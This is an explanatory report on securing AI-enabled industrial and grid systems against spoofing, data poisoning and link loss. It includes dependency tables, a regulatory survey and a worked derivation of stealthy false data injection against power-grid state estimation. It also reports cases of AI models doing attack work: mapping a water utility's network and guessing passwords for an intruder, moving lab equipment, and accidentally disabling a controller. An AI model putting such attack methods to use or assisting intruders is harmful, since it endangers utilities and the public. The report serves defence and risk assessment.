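# Spoofing, data poisoning and loss of machine-to-machine trust in AI-enabled industrial and grid systems

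## What AI does in plants, grids and supply chains, and what it has to trust

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, unlike office IT, which handles email and invoices. It runs power stations, waterworks, refineries, assembly lines, railways and the heating of large buildings. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, much of it developed piecemeal as engineers replaced mechanical controls with digital ones and later connected them to ordinary networks.

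Operators are now adding AI to operational technology (OT). An AI-enabled OT system is an OT system or network with at least one AI component, which might forecast demand, flag a failing machine or, in some places, adjust the equipment itself. The component relies on data from other machines, which are often far away and sometimes belong to another company. Someone who can falsify that data, corrupt the records a model learned from, or cut the link may be able to move physical equipment without touching it. Defending against this takes both computer security and plant engineering, and it starts with knowing how a measurement leads to an action.

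### One reading, there and back

In a hypothetical water tower, a level sensor reports 6.1 metres to a controller, a small industrial computer that engineers call a PLC (programmable logic controller) or an RTU (remote terminal unit), depending on its design. The controller compares the reading with the set point, the level it should maintain, which here is 6.0 metres. It then uses a fixed rule to calculate how far to close the inlet valve, and a motor closes the valve by that amount. The water level changes, the sensor reports again, and the loop repeats without human involvement. Such loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

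The reading also goes to a server in a control centre, which polls the controller at regular intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in a NIST example. The server shows the level on an operator's screen, stores it in a database called a historian and raises an alarm if it leaves its permitted range. Engineers call the whole arrangement SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition. If the operator expects heavy demand that evening and raises the set point to 7 metres, the new value goes to the controller, which opens the valve. On a power grid, the sensors measure voltage and current, and the device being controlled is often a breaker, a switch that cuts a circuit. Some grid devices, such as protective relays, can also act on their own local programming without waiting for the control centre.

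No device in this chain checks the water again. The controller closes the valve when it receives a reading of 6.1, and the operator decides from a screen. If someone on the radio link substitutes a lower number, the tower will overflow even if every later step works correctly. NIST's list of incidents an OT system may face includes false information sent to operators, either to hide an unauthorized change or to provoke a harmful response. Designers of SCADA systems build in a good deal of redundancy, but NIST cautions that it may not be enough against a malicious attack. For example, two sensors that report over the same falsified link will give matching readings.

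### Where the models sit

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort OT and business networks into layers, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven partner bodies issued jointly in December 2025.

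| Purdue level | What is there | Typical part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, breakers, motors | Source of the data that models learn from and check |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and RTUs | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA systems, operator screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
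| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production management systems | Models that predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT, company-wide analysis | Language models and AI agents that help with workflows; analysis of OT and IT data together |

Most AI models used at levels 0 to 3 are small predictive models. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. At those upper levels, a person usually has to accept a bad output before it can affect a valve, whereas a bad output inside a level 1 controller may move the valve before anyone checks it. This division is an industry custom, and it is weakening. CISA and its partners note that vendors now build AI directly into OT devices, some of which may need an internet connection to function, and expect more devices to use AI to modify control.

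### Advising and acting

Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) uses a model called Quartz Solar in its control room. The model combines machine learning with satellite images and weather data to predict solar generation up to 36 hours ahead, and it refines the forecast every minute. Earlier methods relied on weather predictions that updated only every few hours. According to NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*, staff use the forecast to decide how much generation to hold in reserve, which saves roughly £30 million a year. Open Climate Fix, the non-profit that developed the model, reports in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) that it is 2.8 times as accurate as the earlier tools.

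Quartz Solar advises and doesn't switch anything on or off, but a good deal of electricity depends on its advice. On 8 July 2025, British solar output reached 14,023 megawatts, 40% of the country's supply at that moment. A 10% forecast error at that level of output would be about 1,400 megawatts.

The *2025 Year in Review* from California ISO, the state's grid operator, describes a pilot in which a language model helps staff manage requests to take grid equipment out of service for maintenance. Hundreds of documents of operating procedures may apply to a request, and the tool points the operator to the relevant paragraphs. "We're not really doing predictions here", an interviewee says in Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. This tool also gives advice, but it is one step further removed from the equipment.

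Dispatch, the choice of which generators run and how hard, is closer to direct action on the grid. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) describes savings reported by the two US power companies of $20 million from optimizing dispatch and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. The British operator is building its own AI-supported dispatch system, and slides by its programme manager, Ahmadi, titled *Volta programme*, list "enhanced or automated operator decision support" among the goals. Under the roadmap, parts of the new system will run alongside the existing control room process before anyone relies on them.

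It is harder to judge how far AI has moved from advising to acting elsewhere. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that factories, grids and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some operators of mines and of battery, solar and wind farms are exploring AI agents. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security, and names no sites, but the British plans are consistent with this account.

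CISA and its partners describe a fictional but typical factory case in which a model reads an industrial generator's sensor and maintenance records and warns of failures 30 days ahead. The maintenance team decides what to do. If the model is wrong, the owner replaces good equipment too early. In a hypothetical logistics equivalent, a model predicts when lorries will arrive at a refrigerated depot so that the loading bays can be chilled beforehand. If the model sends the new temperature directly to the controllers, it acts. If a shift manager has to approve the change, it advises, at least until the manager starts approving changes out of habit.

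### What the data has to be

Integrity means that nobody has altered or invented a piece of data or a message. Authentication is proof that a message comes from the machine named as its sender. The definitions that CISA and its partners borrow from NIST include authenticity in integrity, but defenders do better to keep the two separate, because a command can arrive unaltered from a machine that should not have sent it.

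Availability means timely and reliable access to data and systems. NESO reports that the solar forecasting service reached over 99.5% availability by the end of its development project, which would mean less than 44 hours of outage over a full year. That is a good figure for accidental outages, but it is less reassuring against an attacker, who can choose when an outage happens.

A reading can have all of these properties and still be false. If someone warms a thermometer in their hand, it will send an authentic, unaltered message on time, but the temperature it reports will be wrong.

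Things can go wrong in three broad ways. The simplest is spoofing, which means presenting a false signal, measurement or identity as a real one. The model works as designed, but its input data misdescribes the world. If an attacker inflates the output readings from a group of solar farms and the forecast comes out 300 megawatts too high, operators will hold 300 megawatts too little in reserve and discover the shortfall when the farms produce less than forecast.

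Data poisoning does its damage earlier, by corrupting the records a model learns from. Suppose a model that monitors pumps is trained on years of vibration records, each labelled "healthy" or "failing", and someone with access to the archive relabels the records of one type of worn bearing as healthy. When a bearing of that type begins to fail months later, the model raises no alarm. Checking the live measurements would not catch the problem, because the sensor is reporting accurately.

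Machines can also lose the ability to verify or even reach each other. In a NIST scenario, a disruption of the microwave network behind a transmission company's SCADA system leaves operators without monitoring or control. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into blackouts that also disable water treatment and pipelines. A working link that cannot be trusted is nearly as troublesome. For example, a controller might receive an order to open a breaker just after the key it uses to check orders has expired. Obeying could mean following an intruder's command, but refusing a genuine order could leave a fault on the line. This kind of loss can also happen without an attacker. Lee asks what happens to a plant whose AI supplier goes out of business overnight.

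### What AI changes, and what it leaves as it was

The controller at the water tower needs one sensor a few metres away. Quartz Solar needs satellite images, weather data and, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025), records of past generation. A control room's decision about reserve power therefore depends on satellites and on archives that other people may keep. Most of the accuracy a model adds comes from data like this, so an operator cannot stop relying on it without losing most of that gain.

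AI also makes faults harder to explain. An engineer can check a fixed rule by hand, for example by working out how far a valve should have closed for an input of 6.1 metres and comparing that with what it did. A trained model has no such rule to check. CISA and its partners therefore expect harder troubleshooting and longer recovery, and they leave open whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for OT. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. This is one person's impression, with no survey behind it, but it fits Lee's complaint that too many industrial organisations cannot establish the cause of an incident even without AI, because they never recorded what happened on the OT network.

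CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control, since problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Engineers already use automatic control because people cannot react reliably within milliseconds, but conventional controllers follow a written, tested rule that stays the same until somebody changes it. A model's accuracy can drift as the plant around it changes, and a model that updates control logic while the plant runs can produce behaviour that nobody tested. A person in the loop helps only where the process leaves time to intervene, and helps less over the years if operators who rely on the model forget how to run the equipment by hand. The agencies count that loss of skill as a separate risk.

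The equipment beneath the AI has hardly changed. NIST gives office IT components a life of three to five years and OT components 10 to 15, and whole OT systems can last beyond 20. A system commissioned in 2006 may well still be running pumps in 2026, on an operating system its maker no longer supports. Its controllers may lack the memory and computing power for added security functions. Operators may be unable to reboot it, and an outage often takes days or weeks to plan. A new model may therefore depend on machines whose designers never expected a hostile message, and the operator can't replace them all just to make the model safer.

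Corporate security programmes typically put confidentiality first, but NIST ranks it last for OT, after safety, availability and integrity, in that order. Elsewhere the same guide puts integrity ahead of availability, and the order probably varies from plant to plant, but confidentiality stays last. This rules out some responses that work well in an office. A bank can freeze an account when a login looks odd, but a waterworks that shuts off whatever it cannot verify may cause the disruption the attacker wanted.

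### The joint guidance of December 2025

Agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the CISA document for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents, and the agencies say owners may also apply it to older statistical models and rule-based automation. It always uses "safety" to mean physical safety, and it does not cover fairness, bias or the misuse of AI to generate harmful content.

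The agencies set out four principles. The first is to understand AI, including its particular risks, how to develop it securely, and what staff need to learn to recognize wrong outputs. The second is for owners to consider whether AI belongs in a given OT setting or whether an established method would do. It also covers protecting OT data, including training data, and what to demand of vendors, such as a way for the operator to switch AI features off. Under the third, governance and assurance, the agencies ask for clear responsibilities and for tests away from live equipment before a system goes into production. Under the fourth, oversight and failsafe practices, operators should keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, keep people involved in critical decisions (language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions), and be able to fall back on conventional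 automation or manual control.

In its announcement, the US National Security Agency, one of the partners, summarized the advice on adoption as integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). All of this advice is voluntary. Auditors also don't yet have much to check systems against because, as CISA and its partners acknowledge, current international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office IT.

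## Finding out what each automated decision depends on, and what to protect first

An operator cannot check every measurement and message with equal care, so it first has to find out which ones its automated decisions depend on. This is best done decision by decision rather than from a list of devices, because a meter that matters little for a monthly report may matter a great deal once a model uses it to run a battery. The procedure has five steps.

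1. List every AI component, including any that suppliers have built into equipment and any that staff have connected to plant data themselves.
2. Write down each decision that a component makes or influences, and whether a person has to approve it.
3. List the inputs to each decision, with the sender of each.
4. For each input, note who could alter it, what independent check exists, and what the equipment does if the input is false or never arrives.
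5. Rank the inputs by the physical consequence of a failure, and then by how easily an attacker could cause it.

A check is independent only if it comes from a different sender and over a different link than the input it checks. Where timing matters, it also needs a different clock. To rank inputs, the security company Forescout recommends looking at reachability, exploitability and process impact. Reachability is whether an attacker can get to the input, and exploitability is how hard the input is to alter from there. Together they make up ease of attack.

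### An invented grid operator

Suppose a regional grid operator has 400 megawatts (MW) of solar farms and a 50 MW battery that can run at full power for two hours. One model forecasts solar output. A second model uses that forecast and the electricity price to decide every five minutes whether the battery should charge or discharge. An engineer approves the amount of reserve generation, but nobody approves the commands sent to the battery. The table lists six inputs in order of priority.

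| Input and sender | Who could alter it | Independent check | If false | If missing | Consequence; ease of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery commands, from the dispatch model | An intruder on the link or in the battery maker's remote-access account | Power flow measured at the substation, sent over a separate link | The battery charges when it should discharge, a swing of up to 100 MW | The battery repeats its last command until it is full or empty | High; easy |
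| Model updates, from the software supplier | The supplier's staff, or an intruder at the supplier | Running past days through the old and new models and comparing results | Both models may make bad decisions for months | The old models keep running and slowly lose accuracy | High; moderate |
| Output meters, from 20 solar farms over a mobile network | Farm owners, their contractors, or an intruder who finds a meter online | Power flow at the substation | Readings 10% too high add 40 MW to the forecast on a sunny day | The forecast relies on weather data alone | Medium; easy |
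| Satellite clock, from navigation satellites | Someone with a transmitter near the antenna | A local clock that keeps time without satellites | With output falling 2 MW a minute before sunset, a ten-minute error is worth 20 MW | Device clocks drift apart | Medium; moderate |
| Weather feed, from a commercial forecaster | An intruder at the forecaster | A second forecaster | The solar forecast is wrong until meter readings correct it | The forecast gets worse beyond the first hour or so | Low; moderate |
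| Price signal, from the market operator | An intruder at the market operator | None: the market's public website uses another link but has the same sender | The battery trades at a loss and may be empty at the evening peak | The battery follows a fixed daily schedule | Low; hard |

The battery commands come first because no person sees them before the battery acts. The second-to-last column also shows a fault that can occur without an attack. If the link fails while the battery is discharging at full power, the battery will keep discharging and run flat within two hours. The maker may have chosen that default years earlier for a different customer, and an engineer can probably change it in an afternoon.

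Inputs are ranked by consequence, with ease of attack used only to break ties. Many risk registers multiply the two scores instead, which can give an easy attack that only costs money the same score as a difficult one that blacks out a town. Ranking by consequence puts model updates above the solar meters, even though the meters are easier to attack. A defender might still reasonably fix the meters first if that only means taking them off the public internet. Ease of attack will also change over time. For example, the market operator signs its prices, and forging a signature is hard today, but quantum computers may make it easier. This affects which keys the operator should replace first.

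A decision in one row can depend on data in another. If someone inflates the solar meter readings, the solar forecast rises, and the dispatch model may empty the battery early because the forecast shows enough sunshine to refill it. An attacker can therefore misdirect the battery without sending it a command. The substation measurement is the check on both the battery and the solar meters, so it needs its own row, and its link needs at least as much protection as their links.

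A finished table would be very useful to an intruder. CISA and its partners similarly warn that when operators collect data in one place to train models, an attacker who obtains it can plan a more precise attack on the process. The operator should store the table and the training data as carefully as its control programs.

### What attackers have done to working plants

Past attacks are the best guide for filling in the ease column. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a campaign that US agencies have tracked since at least March 2026 and attribute to a group they believe to be affiliated with Iran. The intruders used the manufacturers' configuration software to connect to controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. They didn't need a software flaw because anyone could reach these controllers from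 the internet. The FBI found that they had copied control programs and altered the data on operators' screens. Altering that data is a form of spoofing, and a model that read the same data would also have received false values.

The agencies first focused on Rockwell Automation controllers. In July 2026 they extended the warning to Schneider Electric, Siemens and possibly other makes, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Operators therefore can't assume that using an unusual brand of controller keeps them safe.

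Attacks that damage machinery are still uncommon. Help Net Security, citing a roundup by the security company Kaspersky, reports that most of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026 were ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware. Only a handful reached the machinery, including one that wrecked the refrigeration at an Israeli food plant. Malware aimed at Israeli water plants deleted itself because of a programming error, and its function for opening a valve did nothing. Kaspersky's researchers call many such attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy", and the attackers usually did not understand the machinery.

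Some attackers are trying to gain that understanding. Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026) summarizes a yearly Dragos report, which describes one group that mapped control loops across US infrastructure throughout 2025 and another that attacked distributed energy systems in Poland. Mapping control loops is much like drawing up a dependency table, so a defender without such a table may know less about the plant than an intruder does.

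Suppliers are another primary route into OT, according to SANS, a security training institute, because an engineering firm or equipment vendor often has trusted access to dozens of plants. This supports putting the battery maker's remote account and the software supplier's updates near the top of the invented operator's table, although neither risk depends on how capable the models are.

### Attackers who use AI

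In August 2026 five US agencies warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 controllers, a family widely used in factories, energy and water. According to the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), attackers are using AI to write scripts from public information and disguising them as ordinary monitoring tools. They look for internet-exposed controllers that run outdated software or still have default passwords. The agencies report no damage so far, but believe the attackers are studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. They also warn that owners may not realize a contractor's remote access has left a controller exposed.

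In an earlier case, described in Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work. The attacker had shown no prior interest in OT. While exploring the network, Claude found a server that linked the office to the industrial systems, identified it as important and looked for a way in. The attacker then had Claude try many passwords, all of which failed, and Dragos found no sign that anyone got into the OT systems.

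A good password was enough to stop the attack in Monterrey. But within hours of the attacker entering the office network, the model had supplied knowledge the attacker lacked. Dragos says this kind of mapping takes considerably longer by hand, so defenders have less time between a break-in at the office and an attempt on the plant.

### What only laboratories have shown

Laboratory tests in 2026 produced much more alarming results than these two cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests whether models can carry out an attack from start to finish on a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office IT part of the simulation, so its failure gave little information about its skill with OT. In May, the model succeeded in about three of ten attempts, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal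 Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. An operator relying on the April result would have had outdated information within weeks.

By October the consultancy Booz Allen had AI agents moving real equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when something blocked them. They got from a foothold at the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes, so a security team that reviews its logs every morning would not have found out until the next day.

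The security company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial targets, without having them carry the attacks out. The models were given information about the targets and made 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos classed as frontier models succeeded only 18% to 32% of the time, and the best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download, reached 36%. General ability therefore seems to be a poor guide to this skill. Frenos did not name the models, so an operator can't use the results to decide which ones to worry about. A plan is also easier to produce than a working attack, although Frenos thinks better supporting software would have raised the scores.

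Forescout had more difficulty when it tried to attack a controller directly. Its researchers had Claude adapt a known attack from one controller to a similar model by the same maker. The attack worked, but the last stage alone took more than eight hours and cost $536 in computing fees, and a researcher had to keep steering the AI away from dead ends. Forescout acknowledges that the same person might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. When the team tried to extend the attack, the AI accidentally disabled the controller permanently. The difficulty of the attack is therefore little reassurance to a plant owner, because even a clumsy intruder can stop a pump. The accident also points to the risk of giving a defensive AI agent direct access to controllers.

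The testers chose the equipment or simulations used in all of these tests. A real plant may have alarms, staff who notice odd behaviour, and old, undocumented wiring. It may also have weaker passwords than the laboratory, so the results could overstate or understate its vulnerability.

### New weaknesses or old ones

None of the real incidents that Help Net Security, Dragos and the US agencies describe involved a poisoned industrial model, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has poisoned one. Help Net Security also covers fast16, a sabotage program with core components that date from 2005. It corrupted the results of engineering simulations, apparently including work on nuclear weapons, and gave the engineers no sign that anything was wrong. Fast16 isn't a case of data poisoning, because it altered calculations and not training data, but its victims were in much the same position as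 victims of poisoning would be, and the program came to light only some twenty years later.

Experts disagree about how much effort, if any, defenders should spend on AI. Their debate mixes two separate questions: whether attackers who use AI can do anything new, and whether a plant that contains AI can fail in new ways.

Dragos, the more sceptical source on attackers, holds that current models give intruders no new abilities specific to OT and that the attacks it has observed relied on familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords and open paths from office to plant. The Siemens advisory largely supports this, since the new scripts exploited known weaknesses. The Kaspersky roundup, however, suggests that a shortage of engineering knowledge has kept most intruders from doing damage. If models supply that knowledge, a careless password that posed little risk in 2020 may be dangerous in 2026.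 Booz Allen's results support this concern, and Dragos itself expects defences based only on keeping intruders out to become less effective.

For plants that use AI, CISA and its partners list manipulated models and prompt injection (text in a document that a language model treats as an instruction) as AI-specific risks. They add that access control, auditing and encryption still apply. There is a case for further defences even without a known victim, because a login system will accept a genuine meter that someone has tampered with, and a firewall won't detect that an authorized employee has relabelled the maintenance records.

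The record so far favors fixing exposed devices and default passwords first. This costs little and closes the route that intruders used in the Iranian campaign and are looking for in the Siemens one, but it is not enough. The hypothetical grid operator should lock down the battery maker's account and take its meters off the internet this month. It should then test each model update before installing it, because the updates will be the easiest remaining way for an intruder to control the battery.

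### What the rules already require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards for power grid security, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves for the United States. The relevant European Union laws are NIS2, which covers operators of essential services; the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers makers of digital products; and the AI Act. CISA's April 2026 guide to zero trust in operational technology (OT) is voluntary. Zero trust means checking every user and device each time they request access, wherever they are on the network.

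| Rule | Dates | Main duty | Which failures it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-012-2 | Since 1 July 2026 | Protect real-time data that passes between control centres | Spoofing on those links, and loss of the links |
| CIP-015-1 | 1 October 2028 for control centres, 1 October 2030 for other covered sites | Monitor traffic inside the protected network for anomalies | Spoofed commands, by detection only |
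| CISA's zero-trust guide | April 2026, voluntary | Verify users and devices before granting access | Spoofed identities |
| NIS2 | National laws due by 17 October 2024 | Manage security risks, including suppliers and continuity of service, and report serious incidents | All three in general terms |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, product requirements from 11 December 2027 | Makers must sell secure products and fix their flaws | Mainly spoofing and loss of service |
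| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 in the original text; in 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest | Make high-risk AI accurate, robust and secure | Data poisoning and manipulated inputs |

An operator should check which date now applies under the AI Act and whether the Act's high-risk rules cover its system. For electricity, gas, heating and water, those rules apply to AI that serves as a safety component, so a model that trades battery power for profit may well fall outside them. The Act is the only law or rule in the table that addresses data poisoning by name, which leaves many industrial models with no specific legal protection against it.

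CIP-012 covers only data that passes between control centres. The hypothetical operator's solar readings and battery commands travel between a control centre and field equipment, so the operator could comply fully and still leave these, its two easiest targets, unprotected. The Cyber Resilience Act should eventually help protect them, but its product requirements apply to new equipment, and a controller bought in 2015 may run for another decade.

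The CIP standards also leave a gap for small sites, because they place most duties on sites whose failure would have a medium or high impact on the grid, and a single solar farm or battery usually rates as low. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* describes two cases from FERC's 2026 audits in which one control centre ran generators for several companies. Each company rated its own systems as low impact, although together they met the threshold for medium. If one contractor ran five batteries like the one in the table, a single intruder could cause a 500 MW swing. After the 2025 audits, FERC's staff had already advised utilities to count small distributed generators when rating a control centre, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). FERC has since approved another standard, CIP-003-11, to reduce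 the risk of a coordinated attack on low-impact sites, and its approval took effect on 26 May 2026.

FERC staff's 2026 audit report, released on 13 October, also found growing use of AI tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot inside networks that the CIP standards cover, according to the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. The staff connected this use to existing rules on who may have access to protected systems and information, and created no new standard. Ampyx Cyber sees a difficulty in applying those rules because utilities approve access on the assumption that a tool will stay roughly the same until the next review. A supplier can change the model behind a product name or switch on a new feature without anyone at the utility asking for it.

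The consultancy lists changes that should reopen an approval, including a new model version, a new data connection, wider permissions and the removal of a human approval step. An operator should also review its dependency table after any of these changes. If an update allowed the forecasting model to set the reserve level without the engineer's approval, the weather feed should move up from near the bottom.

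## Checking power-grid measurements for coordinated false data

In the invented operator's table, the power meter at the substation checks both the battery and the solar farms, but nothing checks the substation meter. Transmission grid operators address this problem by comparing meters with one another. The flows on connected lines must obey the laws of electricity, so if a set of readings breaks those laws, at least one of them is wrong. Engineers designed this check to find broken meters, which it does well, but it is much less effective against false data injection, in which an attacker changes several measurements together so that they still look consistent.

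### How a control centre estimates the state of a grid

A bus is a junction where lines, generators and customers connect, usually inside a substation. The voltage at each bus rises and falls as a wave, and the timing of the wave differs slightly from bus to bus. Engineers express this difference as an angle. Power flows from the bus whose wave is ahead to the bus whose wave is behind, and for small angles the flow from bus 1 to bus 2 is

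P12 = (θ1 − θ2) / x12

where θ1 and θ2 are the angles and x12 is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Anyone who knows all the angles and reactances can calculate all the flows. Most meters measure power and not angles, however, so the control centre has to work backwards. State estimation means calculating the condition of a whole grid from many imperfect measurements.

In a simplified version that engineers call the DC model, although it describes an alternating-current grid, the measurements and the state are related by

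z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown angles and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H has a row for each meter and a column for each angle, and its entries come from the layout of the grid and the reactances of its lines. A grid normally has more readings than unknowns, and because of the errors no set of angles fits them all exactly. The control centre therefore chooses the angles that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible, giving accurate meters more weight. The solution is

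x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a diagonal matrix that holds one divided by the error variance of each meter.

The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the sensor readings and the readings expected from the estimated state. To test for bad data, the control centre squares each meter's residual, divides it by the meter's error variance, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. With normally distributed errors, this total follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so the operator can choose a threshold that gives a false alarm on, say, 5% of snapshots without bad data. If m − n, which is also the number of spare readings, is zero, any set of readings fits some state perfectly and the test can never raise an alarm.

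### Three buses and two lies

Suppose three buses form a triangle and each line has a reactance of 0.1. Engineers usually give such quantities "per unit", as fractions of a base value, so with a base of 100 MW, a flow of 0.2 means 20 MW. If bus 1 is the reference, with an angle of zero, the flows are P12 = −10θ2, P13 = −10θ3 and P23 = 10(θ2 − θ3). Adding P12 and P23 cancels θ2, so P12 + P23 must equal P13 whatever the angles are.

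| Readings | P12 | P23 | P13 | P12 + P23 − P13 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | Passes |
| Attacker changes P12 only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Alarm |
| Attacker changes P12 and P23 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Passes |

When the attacker raises P12 alone, the least-squares estimate spreads the discrepancy of 0.3 evenly across the three readings, giving flows of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 and residuals of 0.1 in size. If the meters have a typical error of 0.01, the test total is 300, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one spare reading. The operator learns that something is wrong but can't tell which meter is false, because the residuals are all the same size. Identifying it would take more spare readings.

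When the attacker changes P12 and P23 together, every residual is zero, but the estimate is badly wrong. Bus 2 actually receives 20 MW from bus 1 and sends 30 MW to bus 3, so it supplies a net 10 MW. The false readings show it receiving 50 MW and sending nothing on, so it appears to consume 50 MW.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works in any grid under the DC model. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimated state by some list of errors c, and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is x̂ + c, and the new residual is

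(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly the old residual. If the honest readings would have passed, the false ones pass too, however large c is. In the three-bus case, c is a shift of −0.03 in the angle at bus 2. A stricter threshold would not help, since it would only cause more false alarms on honest data. Power engineers had long known that residuals cannot reveal errors of this form, as Dán and Sandberg (2010) point out in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, but broken meters rarely produce such errors by chance.

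### What the wrong estimate does next

Kundur's *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid* reproduces a textbook diagram that groups state estimation with load forecasting, contingency analysis (working out what would happen if a line or generator failed) and the calculation of a secure dispatch. An AI model that does one of the other jobs may have only the estimated state as its information about the grid.

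Suppose lines 1–2 and 2–3 can each carry 40 MW, line 1–3 can carry 60 MW, and the invented operator's 50 MW battery is at bus 2. The true flows are within every line's limit, but the false ones show line 1–2 overloaded at 50 MW. A demand forecaster receives a sudden 60 MW error in the net load at bus 2. To supply the apparent demand locally, the dispatch model discharges the battery at full power and cuts the generator at bus 1 by the same amount.

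The real flow on line 2–3 then rises from 30 to about 47 MW, above its limit. If the attacker keeps adding the same false amounts to the readings, the control room sees only 17 MW on that line. It also sees line 1–2 fall to 17 MW, as the dispatch model predicted, so the model's action seems to have worked. Total generation has not changed, so the grid's frequency gives no warning either. The historian may also store the false state, which would then become part of the forecaster's training data.

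### How hard the attack is

The attacker needs to know H, or something close to it, and change the right readings. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard IEEE test networks, which have 9 to 300 buses. In each, an attacker who could choose any meters needed only four to corrupt part of the estimate. Four are enough because the angle of a bus at the end of a single line affects only four readings: the power injected at that bus and at its neighbour, and the flow measured at each end of the line. These readings come from only two substations.

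Corrupting a particular part of the estimate requires altering more meters. In the 300-bus network, which has 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually shift one chosen angle by altering at most 10, but shifting ten chosen angles took 55 to 140. An attacker limited to whatever meters an intrusion happens to reach needed to reach roughly 30% to 70% of the meters for a reasonable chance of success.

Many of the arguments against taking the attack seriously come from Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), the researchers who discovered it. In this longer version of their original paper, published under the same title, they explain that a grid's configuration changes often, through daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and that normally only the control centre knows the current one. Many of the meters are inside guarded substations. The DC model becomes inaccurate on large grids, and experienced staff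 may notice that something looks odd. They conclude that real-world constraints strictly limit such attacks, which "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids".

Some of these objections are weaker now. Guarding a meter doesn't protect the link that carries its readings, and Dán and Sandberg noted in 2010 that grids often sent such data unencrypted. An intruder who takes over the RTU that collects a substation's readings can change all of them at once, so the number of meters overstates the work. Experienced staff can notice a false estimate only if they see it before the system acts on it, and the invented operator's dispatch model acts every five minutes without approval. Still, all the attacks in these papers are simulations, and a real intruder would have to keep many readings consistent while the grid changed, without a rehearsal.

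### Learning the grid from its own data

An attacker may not need a network diagram. Someone who records the three flows in the example for long enough will find that P12 + P23 − P13 stays near zero, and can design false readings that fit this pattern without knowing any reactances. Statistical methods find the same kind of pattern among hundreds of meters. Xiao and Weng (2026) review a series of such attacks in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* and note that the simpler ones work mainly under the DC model.

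A real grid follows the full AC equations, in which the flow on a line depends on the voltages at both ends and on the sine of the angle difference. The physically possible readings then form a curved surface instead of a flat one, so an attacker who computes false readings with the simplified linear formula will end up off that surface. The error is negligible for small false changes on lightly loaded lines. In the three-bus grid, with an angle difference of 0.05, the simplified formula gives a flow of 0.5, and using the sine changes that by only 0.0002. With a difference of 0.5, the simplified formula gives 5.00 and the sine gives 4.79, a gap that accurate meters would reveal.

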